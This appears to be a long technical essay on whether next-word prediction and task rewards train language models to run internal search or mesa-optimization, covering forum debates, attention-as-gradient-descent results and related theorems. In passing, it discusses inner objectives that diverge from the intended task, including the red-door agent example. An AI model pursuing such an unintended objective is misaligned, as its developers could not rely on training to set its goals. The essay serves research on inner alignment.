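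Programmers often accept a slow program because their own time costs more than a computer's. Vendrov thinks this habit misleads people about gradient descent. A programmer looks for the shortest program that solves a problem exactly, whereas gradient descent looks for the best approximate answer from a computation whose size the developers have fixed. He gives round figures of 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

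That makes five billion operations for each output. A network that compares ten candidates has fewer than 500 million for each, because generating them also takes operations, while a network with a direct rule can use all five billion on the rule. Every setting of the parameters takes the same time to run, so training doesn't penalise search for being slow. Training selects against search if the same operations would have given better predictions when used another way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, so a searching network would also need good heuristics to choose the few worth examining.

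Vendrov suggests that gradient descent might instead find "a diffuse bundle of heuristics", or something for which people have no good intuitions, but he doesn't claim to know. His argument covers only search in the narrow sense, so a network might still steer towards a goal as a thermostat does, perhaps with some controllers setting the targets of others.

He makes an exception for domains with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes. Direct rules have little to exploit there, so search is at little or no disadvantage, and a preference for simple solutions could lead training to select it. He makes another exception for future training methods that might have to compress a model, for instance to train it on many distant machines with slow connections. Most prose has plenty of regularities for heuristics to exploit, so the first exception covers only a small part of next-word training,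 such as puzzles printed with their answers.

A commenter doubted that heuristics could account for what people do. Humans learned to build steam engines without generations of breeding better steam-engine engineers, which seemed to him to require search. Vendrov attributed more of this to culture, since language and imitation let people accumulate knowledge. He also considered AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, superhuman and very unlikely to be evaluating many possibilities before it acts, whereas AlphaZero with its tree search considers tens of thousands of positions before a move. The commenter was certain that AlphaZero's network still searches with the tree search switched off. Vendrov expected that it doesn't, and they decided they were probably using different definitions.

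Wentworth, replying under Vendrov's post, said that listing possible actions and evaluating each one is only "brute force search", and that better methods do very little of it. His main example is gradient descent. Improving a function of a million variables by trial and error would require nudging each variable in turn, which takes a million evaluations per step. Backpropagation, which developers use to train networks, calculates all million slopes with about as much computation as a few evaluations. Dividing the budget by the number of candidates therefore overstates how much computation a good search needs.

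Wentworth's essay also describes saving computation by storing the answers to subproblems that come up often. A network could hold these answers in its parameters and use the forward pass only to combine them.

I think this reply succeeds against the simple arithmetic, but it creates another difficulty.

Efficient search methods examine fewer candidates by making each step depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, each step of gradient descent starts where the last one ended, and Wentworth's shopper can't choose a shop before finding a free hour. A forward pass has room for only a limited number of such steps.

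### Few steps in series

According to *Searching for Search*, a forward pass has a hard cap on its number of serial steps. A transformer also needs a new copy of a routine for each successive use, and the essay points out that gradient descent has to learn every copy separately.

An ordinary chess program contains one evaluation function and can call it any number of times. If that function has 100 million parameters, the program stores only those 100 million however far ahead it looks. A transformer would need a separate copy for each stage of the search, which takes 300 million parameters for three stages and a billion for ten. A transformer's search therefore saves fewer parameters over a collection of heuristics as the search gets longer.

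Searching broadly takes fewer resources than searching deeply. A transformer applies the same layer to every position in the text at once, so it can run one routine on many pieces of text in parallel without storing extra copies of the routine.

The essay also considers what kind of search might fit these limits. The logit lens, a technique for reading a transformer's provisional prediction at intermediate layers, tends to show a candidate answer early on that later layers refine. A network might use that early candidate to work out constraints on the answer, then use those constraints to improve the candidate. This would resemble Wentworth's planner more than a tree search. The essay leaves open the possibility that transformers do no such search and instead use "a giant bag of heuristics".

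The limit comes from the standard transformer's design rather than from next-word prediction. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues built a language model that runs one block of layers repeatedly, as many times as the user wants. Such a model wouldn't need the extra copies. Training a standard transformer by reward doesn't remove the limit on a forward pass, although a model that writes out its reasoning can spread a long calculation over many passes.

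A 2026 post on LessWrong builds on the architectural argument to describe language models as something like giant lookup tables whose entries are shallow circuits, small computations with few steps in series. The circuits are in superposition, meaning that many of them share the same neurons, so the network can hold far more circuits than it could if each had its own. Each layer of GPT-3 works with lists of 12,288 numbers, and adding up that many numbers in pairs takes 13 or 14 rounds. A layer performs several such sums in succession, so a hundred layers perform thousands of elementary steps in series, while an ordinary processor performs billions of steps per second.

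The author's evidence comes from watching models work. They often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to devise a new one. In 2019 the author would have expected systems as capable as those of early 2026 to be ruthless optimizers, but they mostly didn't seem to be. These observations can't distinguish a library of shallow circuits from a search that makes poor use of feedback. The author also acknowledges not having worked out how written reasoning affects the argument.

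Much of the discussion concerned how much information a model can carry from one word to the next. One commenter pointed out that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text, gives the model access to its internal states at earlier positions as well as to the tokens. The tokens alone would be a severe bottleneck, since each carries only about ten bits, but in a model of GPT-3's size the internal states add more than a million numbers for each earlier token. The model can therefore compute something in an early layer at one word and use the result in later layers at every following word.

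This gives the model a much larger memory without allowing a longer calculation. Only layers above 40 can use a result from layer 40, so a chain of steps that never passes through a written token can't have more steps than the model has layers.

Another commenter expected the circuits to be even shorter than the author supposed, but thought they ran in sequence, with each one's output determining which ran next. He believed a large enough structure of this kind could be "very agentic". If he is right, finding only shallow circuits in a network wouldn't show that the whole network lacks goals or plans.

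Gradient descent may also favour shallow circuits for a reason unrelated to the number of layers. Evolution keeps random changes that help over an animal's lifetime, so every use of a general ability counts towards whether it is kept. Gradient descent instead calculates the adjustment that would most improve the prediction on each training example. A commenter suggested that this favours local patterns over general abilities, though he considered the theory unpolished. An obvious weakness is that training averages the adjustments over many examples, so a change that helps a little with thousands of different documents survives better than one that helps with a single document.

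### Maxwell's argument for look-ahead

The arguments so far concern whether a transformer has enough compute to search. In 2020, John Maxwell started a debate on LessWrong about whether training a model to predict text selects for search. He argued that GPT-3 could lower its training loss by learning to do something like beam search internally.

Programmers use beam search to generate text from a trained language model. If a program always picks the most probable next word, it can reach a point where no good continuation exists. Beam search instead keeps several partial continuations, say two, extends each by a word, keeps the two most probable results, and repeats. Maxwell's example was a poem about cheeses in which the most probable next word was "orange". Hardly anything rhymes with "orange", so a search that looked a line ahead would find more good continuations starting with "marigold".

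Maxwell imagined a predictor that runs beam search using ordinary GPT, looks at the first words of the completions, and averages the result with GPT's own predictions. On the poem, its predictions would be closer to what a poet would write. Gradient descent moves the parameters towards better predictions, so he reasoned that it would move them towards a structure that looks ahead in the same way. He thought beam search would suit a transformer because it needs fewer serial steps than most optimization methods, and because attention already works by finding high-scoring items and passing them on.

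He didn't know how often such cases arise, and said that a model might find it easier to learn which words are hard to rhyme. He was concerned that a model might learn to plan for tasks where actual planning helps, such as predicting the solution to a "black to move and win in 6 turns" chess problem, and then plan in contexts that nobody expected.

The commenter nostalgebraist compared predicting text to predicting the weather, where even the best possible forecast gets rapidly worse the further ahead it goes. A predictor with an independent 60% chance of getting each word right will get six in a row right less than 5% of the time. People write to tell readers things they couldn't have worked out from the text so far. The writer's identity is also unknown. "Orange" would be the right prediction if the writer wanted to illustrate Maxwell's point, but in Maxwell's own post the next token was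 an ellipsis.

Another participant answered that look-ahead only has to make the next prediction a little better, even if it is inaccurate. This seems right for short distances. The weather comparison is better evidence against looking several sentences ahead than one or two words ahead. Someone else wondered whether a network that had learned short look-ahead would easily extend it, but thought this less likely in a transformer than in a recurrent network, and nostalgebraist agreed.

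Experience with beam search also counts against Maxwell's example. Commenters reported that it makes long, open-ended text repetitive, although it helps with translation, where there is more of a right answer. People don't usually write the most probable thing, and Maxwell acknowledged that this might prevent beam search from improving predictions.

### "A" or "an"

David Krueger, commenting as capybaralet, objected that a model that already knows the correct probabilities for the next word can't improve them by looking ahead. Maxwell replied that he meant models that don't yet know them. Another commenter's example, the choice between "a" and "an", shows how both can be right.

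Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the opening "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is an article, but the right article depends on a noun that hasn't appeared yet. Suppose that writers continue as follows:

| Noun | Probability | Article |
|---|---|---|
| accountant | 0.65 | an |
| auditor | 0.10 | an |
| bookkeeper | 0.20 | a |
| clerk | 0.05 | a |

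The correct probability for "an" is the sum over the nouns that take it:

$$p(\text{an} \mid \text{text}) = 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75.$$

A crude predictor that knew only that "a" is much more common than "an" in English might give "an" a probability of 0.15. Its average loss on the article would be 1.46, compared with 0.56 for a predictor that gives "an" 0.75. Maxwell's argument applies to the crude predictor, which would do much better if it considered the possible nouns. He added that real models remain imperfect even at the end of training, so look-ahead can always improve their predictions.

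Krueger's objection applies to the predictor that already gives "an" a probability of 0.75. He appealed to conservation of expected evidence, the rule that a probability should equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have after learning more. Someone who learned the noun would become certain of "an" in 75% of cases and certain of "a" in the rest, so the average probability of "an" would still be 0.75. Going through the nouns a second time therefore wouldn't change the prediction.

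But the rule doesn't determine how the network arrives at 0.75. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes next-word models as learning the result of the sum over later tokens without computing the sum. Krueger allowed that estimating the result efficiently in one forward pass "might involve approximations to beam search sometimes", which is what Maxwell had in mind.

For this sentence, a network could learn that "financial records" tends to lead to "an", without representing any noun. It could also represent "accountant" in advance, making "an" more probable, or it could weigh all four nouns. All three methods can give the same prediction and the same loss. Only weighing the nouns involves comparing alternatives, and even then the network adds up their probabilities instead of keeping the best one. Representing "accountant" in advance is look-ahead, but it needn't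 involve search. Hanna and Ameisen found that this kind of look-ahead affects the article in real models.

Nostalgebraist doubted that a network would have a good predictor in one part and a look-ahead procedure running on top of it, as Maxwell imagined. The procedure would take a lot of parameters and provide little benefit. In the accountant sentence, a few learned associations would be enough.

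Predicting the article correctly also differs from planning what to write. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) explains that during training a model predicts each word from the document's own preceding words, whereas in use it continues text that includes its own output. If the document says "an", the model has to predict a noun after "an" whatever probability it gave "an", so favouring "a" doesn't make the noun any easier to predict. In a later forum discussion, some people called a model myopic if it represents only the next word, and others if it never sacrifices accuracy on the next word to do better on later ones. Representing later words helps a model predict the accountant sentence, but making that sacrifice does not.

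Maxwell suggested reducing the incentive for look-ahead by training models to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, as with the earlier model BERT. To fill the blank in "is ___ accountant", a model can read the noun instead of anticipating it. He noted that some incentive would remain, for example when the missing word is a strong player's move in a chess game.

He also proposed testing whether adding beam search to the predictor would make it give real text a higher probability. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) reports a similar experiment. A transformer that consulted sampled continuations before predicting each token outperformed ordinary transformers with more parameters on several tasks. On some of those tasks, however, the gain may have come from the extra computation rather than the content of the continuations. The result supports Maxwell's claim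 that look-ahead could improve prediction, but the researchers built the look-ahead in themselves, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find it.

### Between search and heuristics

Search and heuristics differ by degree, though the debate has treated them as alternatives. A beginner at chess might consider thirty moves, an expert three, and a perfect player only the best one. Better heuristics leave fewer moves to compare, so the perfect player doesn't search at all in the narrow sense. Vendrov similarly said that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action and would simply be control.

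In *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), Rubi Hudson argues that the distinction between selection and control is even less clear inside a neural network. One can describe a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down". A search with no fixed length can't run in a forward pass, so a network can only approximate it with a series of heuristics. Hudson concludes that selection and control are both "variations on a pile of heuristics".

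Hudson also tried to define search in a way that covered every kind, but judged the result too broad to be useful. He suggests looking instead for smaller operations, such as generating, scoring, modifying and discarding options. Even a network that performed all of these might not have a consistent objective, so finding them wouldn't necessarily reveal what the network was optimizing for.

If Hudson is right, gradient descent could produce both the bundles of heuristics that Vendrov expects and the general-purpose search that Wentworth expects. The arguments about computation and layers give reasons to expect few comparisons and short chains of steps, but less reason to expect each heuristic to be tied to one kind of text. A rule that links "financial records" to "an" is useless in a maze, but rules for proposing a step, predicting where it leads and judging the result could work in mazes,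 proofs and chess problems.

That difference matters more for safety than the number of candidates a network examines. Maxwell said he cared less about the word "mesa-optimization" than about the risk of planning that turns up in unexpected domains. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* argues that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. Under such a definition, a model made entirely of heuristics could be a mesa-optimizer if together they pursued an objective in situations unlike its training.

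## The case that next-word prediction selects for learning from the prompt

A network's learned heuristics can only reflect patterns in its training data, and many documents have patterns of their own. Suppose a puzzle page reads "glim 3 = 7, glim 5 = 11, glim 10 =". If no earlier page has used the word "glim", the network's parameters can't contain the answer. A reader who compares the two examples will probably guess that "glim" means doubling and adding one, and will answer 21. Ordinary documents pose a milder version of this problem. Novelists invent names and programmers have their own habits for naming variables, so a predictor that picks these up from the first page will predict later pages better.

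Some researchers think next-word prediction mainly selects for the ability to learn from the prompt. The web contains far more patterns specific to single documents than a network could store, so gradient descent lowers the prediction error more by producing a general procedure for inferring them from the prompt. The procedure is in the parameters, but what it infers about a particular document exists only in the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it processes the text. If the procedure works by adjusting a temporary model until it fits the prompt, the network is running an optimization of its own.

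Like the argument for general search, this view starts from the premise that variety in training favours general methods. On this view, though, the method that training finds fits patterns and doesn't need to plan.

### Learning after training has stopped

In 2020, LessWrong readers discussed an experiment in which a network kept improving at its task after its parameters had stopped changing. Researchers had trained the network with reinforcement learning on bandit problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Each episode had new machines, and the trained network tried them out before settling on the one that paid best. Abram Demski asked why people treated this as evidence for mesa-optimizers when they had said so little about the same ability in GPT-3.

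One possible reason was that the bandit network was recurrent and could carry information from one choice to the next, whereas GPT-3 has no separate memory and works from the text so far. The commenter Gwern replied that this makes little difference, because a large enough transformer can recompute from the full history anything a recurrent network would have stored.

Demski also considered whether the ability counted as learning. A weather predictor for a place where wet days tend to come in runs will expect another wet day after the first, which could pass for learning from a single example. If the weather there sometimes alternates, sometimes comes in long spells and sometimes repeats a pattern such as rain-rain-sun, a predictor that handles all of these starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm, but it may still be only a very good model of the local weather. Demski thought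 that with enough variety, a general way of adapting might become easier to learn than all the specific patterns.

Demski distinguished learning a task from locating one. When GPT-3 is given a few sums in its prompt, it probably uses them to identify the task as arithmetic, which it had already learned in training, rather than to learn how to add. Demski admitted that the distinction gets very fuzzy, and he wasn't sure how to classify a parody of Harry Potter. But he thought it mattered for safety, because a model that learns new tasks while running is less constrained by its training than one that only locates them, so it has more room to pursue something its developers didn't intend.

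Rohin Shah objected that the bandit result was basic theory. Any good policy for a bandit problem has to depend on the payouts so far, just as any program that plays Pong has to look at the ball. He thought a policy that responded sensibly to its observations sounded like a discovery because researchers call methods for bandit problems "learning algorithms". The experimenters had looked only at behaviour, so Shah considered the result almost no evidence that the parameters encoded a search. Another reader had suggested a simple rule that would work: nine times out of ten, choose the option that paid best over the last ten rounds, and otherwise choose at random.

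Hubinger agreed with Shah and thought he had made the same point himself. A training algorithm changes the parameters only after the model has acted, so if acting well depends on working something out during the episode, the model has to do that itself. Hubinger therefore gave language modelling as an example of a task that requires learning within a forward pass. Mikulik at first asked everyone to stop using the word "learning" because it could mean so many different things. He later conceded Shah and Hubinger's point, but still maintained that a model could learn from its prompt in Hubinger's sense without containing anything like a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

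Nobody in the exchange doubted that a good predictor has to respond to its prompt. To find out whether it does so by optimizing something, researchers needed a specific hypothesis about its internal computation.

### How attention can carry out gradient descent

The most developed hypothesis is that transformers fit a small model to the prompt by gradient descent. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues present it in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, starting with a proof that a single attention layer can perform one step of gradient descent.

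Consider the sequence 1, 2, 4. To predict the next number, we might assume that each number is $w$ times the one before and look for the best $w$. The sequence contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the squared-error loss on them is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - w)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(4 - 2w)^2.$$

At $w = 0$ the loss is 10 and its slope is $-(1 \times 2) - (2 \times 4) = -10$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta = 0.1$ raises $w$ from 0 to $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which reduces the loss to 2.5 and makes the prediction for the number after 4 equal to 4. With $\eta = 0.2$, the step raises $w$ to 2, which reduces the loss to zero and makes the prediction 8.

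An attention layer can get the same predictions without ever computing $w$. In attention, the current position produces a query, and each earlier position offers a key and a value. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, then adds up the values in proportion to their scores. Standard attention first applies a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to one. The proof uses linear attention, which leaves softmax out. Let the query be the current number, 4, and let each example supply its first number as the key and its second as the value:

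| Example | Key | Value | Score (key × 4) | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 → 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Total | | | | 40 |

Multiplying the total by 0.1 gives 4, and multiplying it by 0.2 gives 8, as before. The two methods agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order.

The general version replaces the numbers with lists of numbers $s_1, s_2, \dots$ and $w$ with a matrix $\Phi$. The loss on the sequence up to position $t$ is

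$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2,$$

and one gradient step from $\Phi = 0$ leads to the prediction

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = \eta \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1}\,(s_i^\top s_t).$$

The right-hand side is linear attention with keys $s_i$, values $s_{i+1}$ and query $s_t$. The layer computes this at every position in parallel. The full result also allows the step to start from a nonzero matrix, which training can store in the parameters.

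The construction works only if each position holds both the current observation and the previous one, since otherwise the layer has no examples to use. An ordinary transformer receives one observation per position, so an earlier layer would have to copy each observation to the next position. If the hypothesis is right, trained networks should contain such a layer.

A single step is also a crude way to fit a model, because the same step size applies to all sequences after training, and a step that suits one can be far too large for another. For 1, 3, 9, the step size of 0.2 that worked before gives $w = 6$, so the layer predicts 54 instead of 27. Dividing by the sum of the squared keys, instead of multiplying by a fixed step size, corrects this. It gives $w$ = 10/5 = 2 for the first sequence and 30/10 = 3 for the second, both correct.

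With lists of numbers, this division becomes multiplication by an inverse matrix, and a gradient step corrected this way is called preconditioned. Von Oswald and colleagues show that a stack of linear attention layers can approximate the inverse more closely with each layer, and that a single gradient step then gives nearly the best possible fit. Repeating the plain step in every layer works less well because each position can use only the text before it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, explains that such constructions amount to taking gradient steps one example at a time with a step size that never shrinks, and they may never reach the best fit.

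All of this establishes that suitable parameters exist. It leaves open whether gradient descent would find them.

### What networks trained on invented sequences learn

Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in synthetic sequences. Each sequence followed its own randomly drawn rule, a matrix that rotated or reflected the current state to give the next one, with some noise. The researchers drew a new rule every time, partly to imitate the variability of web text. To reach the lowest loss, a network had to infer each rule from the sequence rather than memorise any one rule. In some experiments the network received the whole state, in others only part of it, and in others the rule was nonlinear.

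The clearest results came from the simplest network, a single layer of linear attention that received its observations already paired. After training, its parameters had almost exactly the pattern in the proof. Its outputs perfectly matched those of one gradient step once the researchers fitted the step size and starting matrix.

Deeper networks were harder to interpret. In a six-layer linear network, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with a 16-parameter expression, and predictions hardly changed. They found it difficult to match this expression to their multi-layer construction, so they used probes, simple linear models that estimate a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The probes recovered the next observation more accurately at later layers and later in the sequence, as one would expect if the network were gradually improving a fit. They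 also recovered the preconditioned inputs, an intermediate quantity that the construction requires and that a network using some other method would be less likely to compute.

Standard softmax transformers gave similar results. The first layer learned to attend to the current and previous positions, which is the copying the hypothesis predicts. At each sequence length, networks with three and seven attention layers made almost the same errors as three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform as well as possible, not to match the networks.

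The single layer's parameters are much better evidence than the matching errors, because they let the researchers compare the mechanism itself. Least squares is close to the best possible method for these sequences, so any network that predicted them well would have a similar error curve, whatever method it used.

They also compared their hypothesis with a rival, the induction head. This is a two-layer circuit that finds the earlier point in the text most like the current one and predicts what came next there. If "glim 3 = 7" appears early in a document and "glim 3 =" appears later, an induction head will predict 7, but it has no way to get 21 for "glim 10". It also does poorly when observations consist of many numbers, because close matches become rare. In the researchers' tests, the error of this kind of retrieval grew with the number of dimensions, while the error of least squares hardly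 changed. Retrieval also depends on softmax to single out the best match. When the observations had enough dimensions, the researchers could replace softmax with linear attention in any layer after the first with little effect on the predictions.

A further experiment tested the trained networks on a task they had not been trained on. The researchers presented a list of inputs and answers, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, where one fixed rule turned each input into its answer. The networks' predictions of the answers improved as the list went on. The networks still did worse than a method designed for the task, because they continued to treat every neighbouring pair as an example. A list of ten inputs, each followed by its answer, contains ten real examples and nine false ones, each pairing an answer with the unrelated input after it. The false examples made the error rise briefly before it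 fell, which also happens in large language models. Training a separator token to go between the examples removed much of the problem.

In one respect these experiments say little about generic training. The sequences are varied, since each follows a new rule, but they all belong to one narrow domain. The bandit problems were narrow in the same way, and there the training was by reward. In both cases the network had to find out something that changed from one episode to the next and that its inputs gradually revealed. Next-word prediction on web text has this feature in abundance, but a domain-specific objective can have it too. Training on worded maths problems has less of it, because the rules of arithmetic are the same in every problem. (Other researchers have varied the number of rules in the training data to see when a network stops memorising them.)

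### When training arrives at a gradient step

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, asked when training provably leads to the construction. They analysed a single layer of linear attention that learns to predict sequences of the form $x_{t+1} = W x_t$. Each sequence has a new matrix $W$, which multiplies each coordinate by its own random number of absolute value 1, so coordinates change from step to step but never grow or shrink in absolute value. The analysis assumes gradient descent with infinitely small steps and parameters that start in a convenient diagonal pattern.

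The result of training depends on how the first item of each sequence is distributed. If its coordinates are independent, average zero and have finite moments (averages of their powers), training converges to a layer that takes one gradient step from zero on the squared error over the prompt. Independent draws from a normal distribution centered on zero meet these conditions. This convergence wasn't obvious in advance, because the loss isn't a simple bowl shape.

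But the resulting layer can be a poor predictor. For long sequences, the influence of the other coordinates averages out, and the prediction for a coordinate of size $x$ is the correct value multiplied by $k x^2$, where $k$ depends on the step size that training chose. Training minimises the average squared error, which is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x^2 (1 - k x^2)^2\big],$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

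$$k = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x^4]}{\mathbb{E}[x^6]}.$$

For a standard normal distribution, $\mathbb{E}[x^4]$ is 3 and $\mathbb{E}[x^6]$ is 15, so $k$ is 1/5. The average of $x^2$ is 1, so on average the layer predicts a fifth of the correct value, no matter how long the prompt is. This is the step-size problem from the sequences 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 9. Large coordinates need a small step. They also contribute most of the squared error, so training produces a step that is too small for the rest.

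Zheng and colleagues prove that the layer recovers the true sequence only under a stronger condition, which amounts to the one learned step size being right for every starting point. Common distributions don't meet this condition. The example they found that does is rather artificial, because its first item has a single nonzero coordinate, always of the same absolute size $c$. Then $k = 1/c^2$, so $k x^2 = 1$ and the prediction is exact.

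They then dropped the first condition and started every sequence from a list of ones. They proved that training then does not lead to a plain gradient step unless the off-diagonal parameters are forced to stay at zero. In simulations, the layer learned something closer to a preconditioned step. They expect this to be typical when the condition fails, though they haven't proved it. Other simulations started from ordinary random parameters, and these still showed the diagonal structure and gave the same test results, so the convenient initial parameters may matter less than the distribution of the data.

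The theorem confirms that next-item prediction can train a network to perform a gradient step even when nobody specifies one. It also suggests that plain gradient descent is a special case, since training finds whatever correction to the step best suits its data. With one linear layer, even the best available procedure may perform poorly. Deeper networks can do better, as the experiments with six and seven layers suggested.

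### From small networks to language models

Much of the other evidence for the gradient-descent account comes from networks that researchers trained directly on lists of regression problems. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises several of these results, including one by Ahn and colleagues that the best setting of such a network performs a single step of preconditioned gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this training forces a network to learn from examples, so they moved to sequence prediction. Their sequences, however, consist of continuous quantities and lack the layered structure of language, and the researchers say that more work is needed outside this controlled setting.

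Language models do contain one part of the mechanism, the copying layer. This layer is also the first half of an induction head, and induction heads form at close to the same point in training as in-context learning improves. But this supports the retrieval account at least as much as the gradient-descent account, since both begin by copying and differ in what the later layers do.

Work on full-size language models has found looser correspondences. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) studied prompts that contain sample answers with scores attached. They proved that attention can weight the samples by score in the way that REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, weights a model's attempts by reward. The correspondence is exact only under simplifying conditions and concerns the direction in which the prompt shifts the network's activations.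 In tests on several language models, the outputs moved towards the high-scoring samples, and attention to a sample correlated strongly with its score. These results are consistent with REINFORCE, but also with the simpler hypothesis that models have learned from web text to imitate whatever is rated highly.

Other evidence suggests that language models learn little from the examples in their prompts. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al., 2022) found that models can do nearly as well when those examples have random labels. Gradient descent on randomly labelled examples should go badly wrong. In the sequence 1, 2, 4, changing the examples to 1 → 4 and 2 → 1 would change the sum of the products from 10 to 6 and the fitted $w$ from 2 to 1.2. A model that only uses the examples to recognise a familiar task, which Demski called locating a task, would be much less affected, because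 examples with random labels still show what kind of question is coming and what form the answer takes.

The result can't cover every case, since a model given random labels could answer the "glim" puzzle only by luck. It suggests that language models locate tasks they already know, but it doesn't show what they do with unfamiliar ones.

Another test of the account is whether the order of examples matters. A full gradient step adds up one term per example, so order doesn't affect it, but language models often change their answers when someone rearranges the examples in a prompt. This counts against the simplest version of the account, but not against the version that *Beyond the Black Box* describes, in which each step uses one example and starts from where the previous step ended, so order can matter.

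*Context Collapse* also covers a different explanation, that a model averages over the hypotheses consistent with the prompt. For "glim", it would give most weight to doubling and adding one, and a little to stranger rules that also fit. The two explanations needn't conflict. Von Oswald and colleagues note that the rule their networks fit is also the most probable one given the data and how they generated it, so gradient descent could be how a network does this kind of inference. For language, nobody has identified a loss and a set of temporary parameters as precisely as von Oswald and colleagues did for a single layer of linear attention.

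### Whether this is mesa-optimization

Von Oswald and colleagues took the term "mesa-optimizer" from Hubinger and colleagues and described their networks as a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization. The label fits on a literal reading, because the base optimizer is gradient descent on next-item prediction, the mesa-objective is squared error on the prompt, and the network moves through possible values of $\Phi$ towards one that has a low error. A commenter had defended the same usage in a forum discussion of the group's earlier work on regression problems.

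Another commenter replied that the 2019 definition requires the objective to be explicitly represented in the network, and here it isn't. He contrasted a program that can work out the slope of any function with one that computes a single fixed formula, which happens to be the slope of some function. The attention layer is the second kind. For example, to minimise absolute error instead of squared error, it would have to use only the sign of each value in the first step, and no input or setting makes it do this. He called the label vacuous unless the objective can be changed, since any program maximises *some* function if one can choose the function afterwards.

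The person who posted the paper accepted that retargetability mattered and asked how much of it was enough, but nobody offered a cutoff. One hypothetical case was a circuit that the prompt could switch between three different losses. Another was a circuit that an experimenter could switch between them by changing one parameter.

The two senses of "search" don't settle the question either. In the narrow sense, a seven-layer network that takes about seven steps examines very few candidates, and Vendrov had already said that a network running five steps of gradient descent wouldn't be very search-like. In the broad sense, the network accepts any sequence and returns a good fit, but its goal is always to fit. Sourbut had raised a very similar case, the standard formula for fitting a line to data, as an objection to Wentworth's definition.

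Other critics thought the argument about definitions missed what made mesa-optimizers worrying. One wrote that "most functions are perfectly safe to optimize", and that the danger comes when an inner objective concerns consequences in the world. The objective of a network that minimises squared error over its prompt doesn't depend on what happens after the prediction. The commenter who had defended the label answered that an optimizer needn't seek power, or else the gradient descent that trains neural networks wouldn't count as one. His critic agreed that these were optimizers, but said most of the concern had been about a different kind.

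The networks show, on a small and harmless scale, how an inner objective can differ from the task. In training, every neighbouring pair of observations was a real example of the rule, so fitting all of them was correct. On the lists of inputs and answers, half of the pairs were meaningless, and the networks competently fitted those too. The red-door agent makes the same kind of mistake. However, the networks have no way to act on their objective beyond the next prediction.

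Engineers have since built this sort of fitting into networks on purpose. Von Oswald and colleagues designed an attention layer, the mesa-layer, that solves the least-squares problem exactly. A two-layer network containing one outperformed all their standard transformers on the invented sequences. *MesaNet* develops a version that trains efficiently on modern hardware, and describes several recent alternatives to standard attention, such as DeltaNet and Mamba, as approximately solving a regression problem over the prompt. A designer chose the mesa-layer's inner objective and wrote it into the architecture, so the layer isn't a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition, even though it performs the same function as the mechanism that training produced.

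## The case that rewards on particular tasks select for search more strongly

In next-word training, a model's outputs can't change the text that follows, so favouring "marigold" over "orange" in Maxwell's poem about cheeses doesn't make the next line easier to predict. But if a model writes the poem itself and is rewarded for the finished verse, choosing "marigold" helps because the model can then find a rhyme. Such a model benefits from considering how each word will affect the rest of the poem.

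Some people think that narrow rewards do more than prediction to produce search, mainly because they expect search to come from hard problems and from a score that depends on the result. They can still accept that broad training favours general methods.

### Five differences between the tasks

| | Next-word prediction | Rewarded maths problems | Rewarded news summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Almost everything people write about | One kind of problem | One kind of writing, on many subjects |
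| Difficulty of each instance | Mostly low, occasionally extreme | Several linked steps that must all be right | A long article to read, but many acceptable answers |
| Information per token of training | Up to several bits | About one bit for a whole answer | One noisy score for a whole summary |
| Trained on its own outputs? | No | Yes | Yes |
| May it reason in writing first? | No | Yes | Not in the 2019 and 2020 projects |

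The difficulty of maths problems is the clearest reason to expect rewards on them to select for search. Suppose a problem takes eight calculations. A model that gets each one right 90% of the time will reach the right answer in about 43% of attempts. If it learns to notice and fix half of its errors, each step becomes 95% reliable and the success rate rises to 66%. Rewarding the final answer therefore selects strongly for checking. Next-word training on a printed solution selects for it only weakly, because the earlier steps on the page are already correct. Rewards for summaries fall in between, because the model chooses its own words, but one clumsy sentence doesn't ruin a summary the way one wrong calculation ruins an answer.

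Prediction provides far more information than rewards do. Nottingham (2025), in *why don't we explicitly train models to be good at generalization?*, reports Toby Ord's estimate that prediction supplies 3 to 16 bits per token, while a pass-or-fail reward supplies one bit per 10,000 tokens. The podcaster Dwarkesh, in *bits per sample*, adds that each sample carries much less information for most of reward training. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, finding out whether it succeeded gives it only 0.08 bits on average.

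A model may need to absorb little information from this kind of training. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* describes an experiment that rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters for correct answers to about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that makes about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Training a small add-on with about 3 million parameters gave the same performance as adjusting the whole network.

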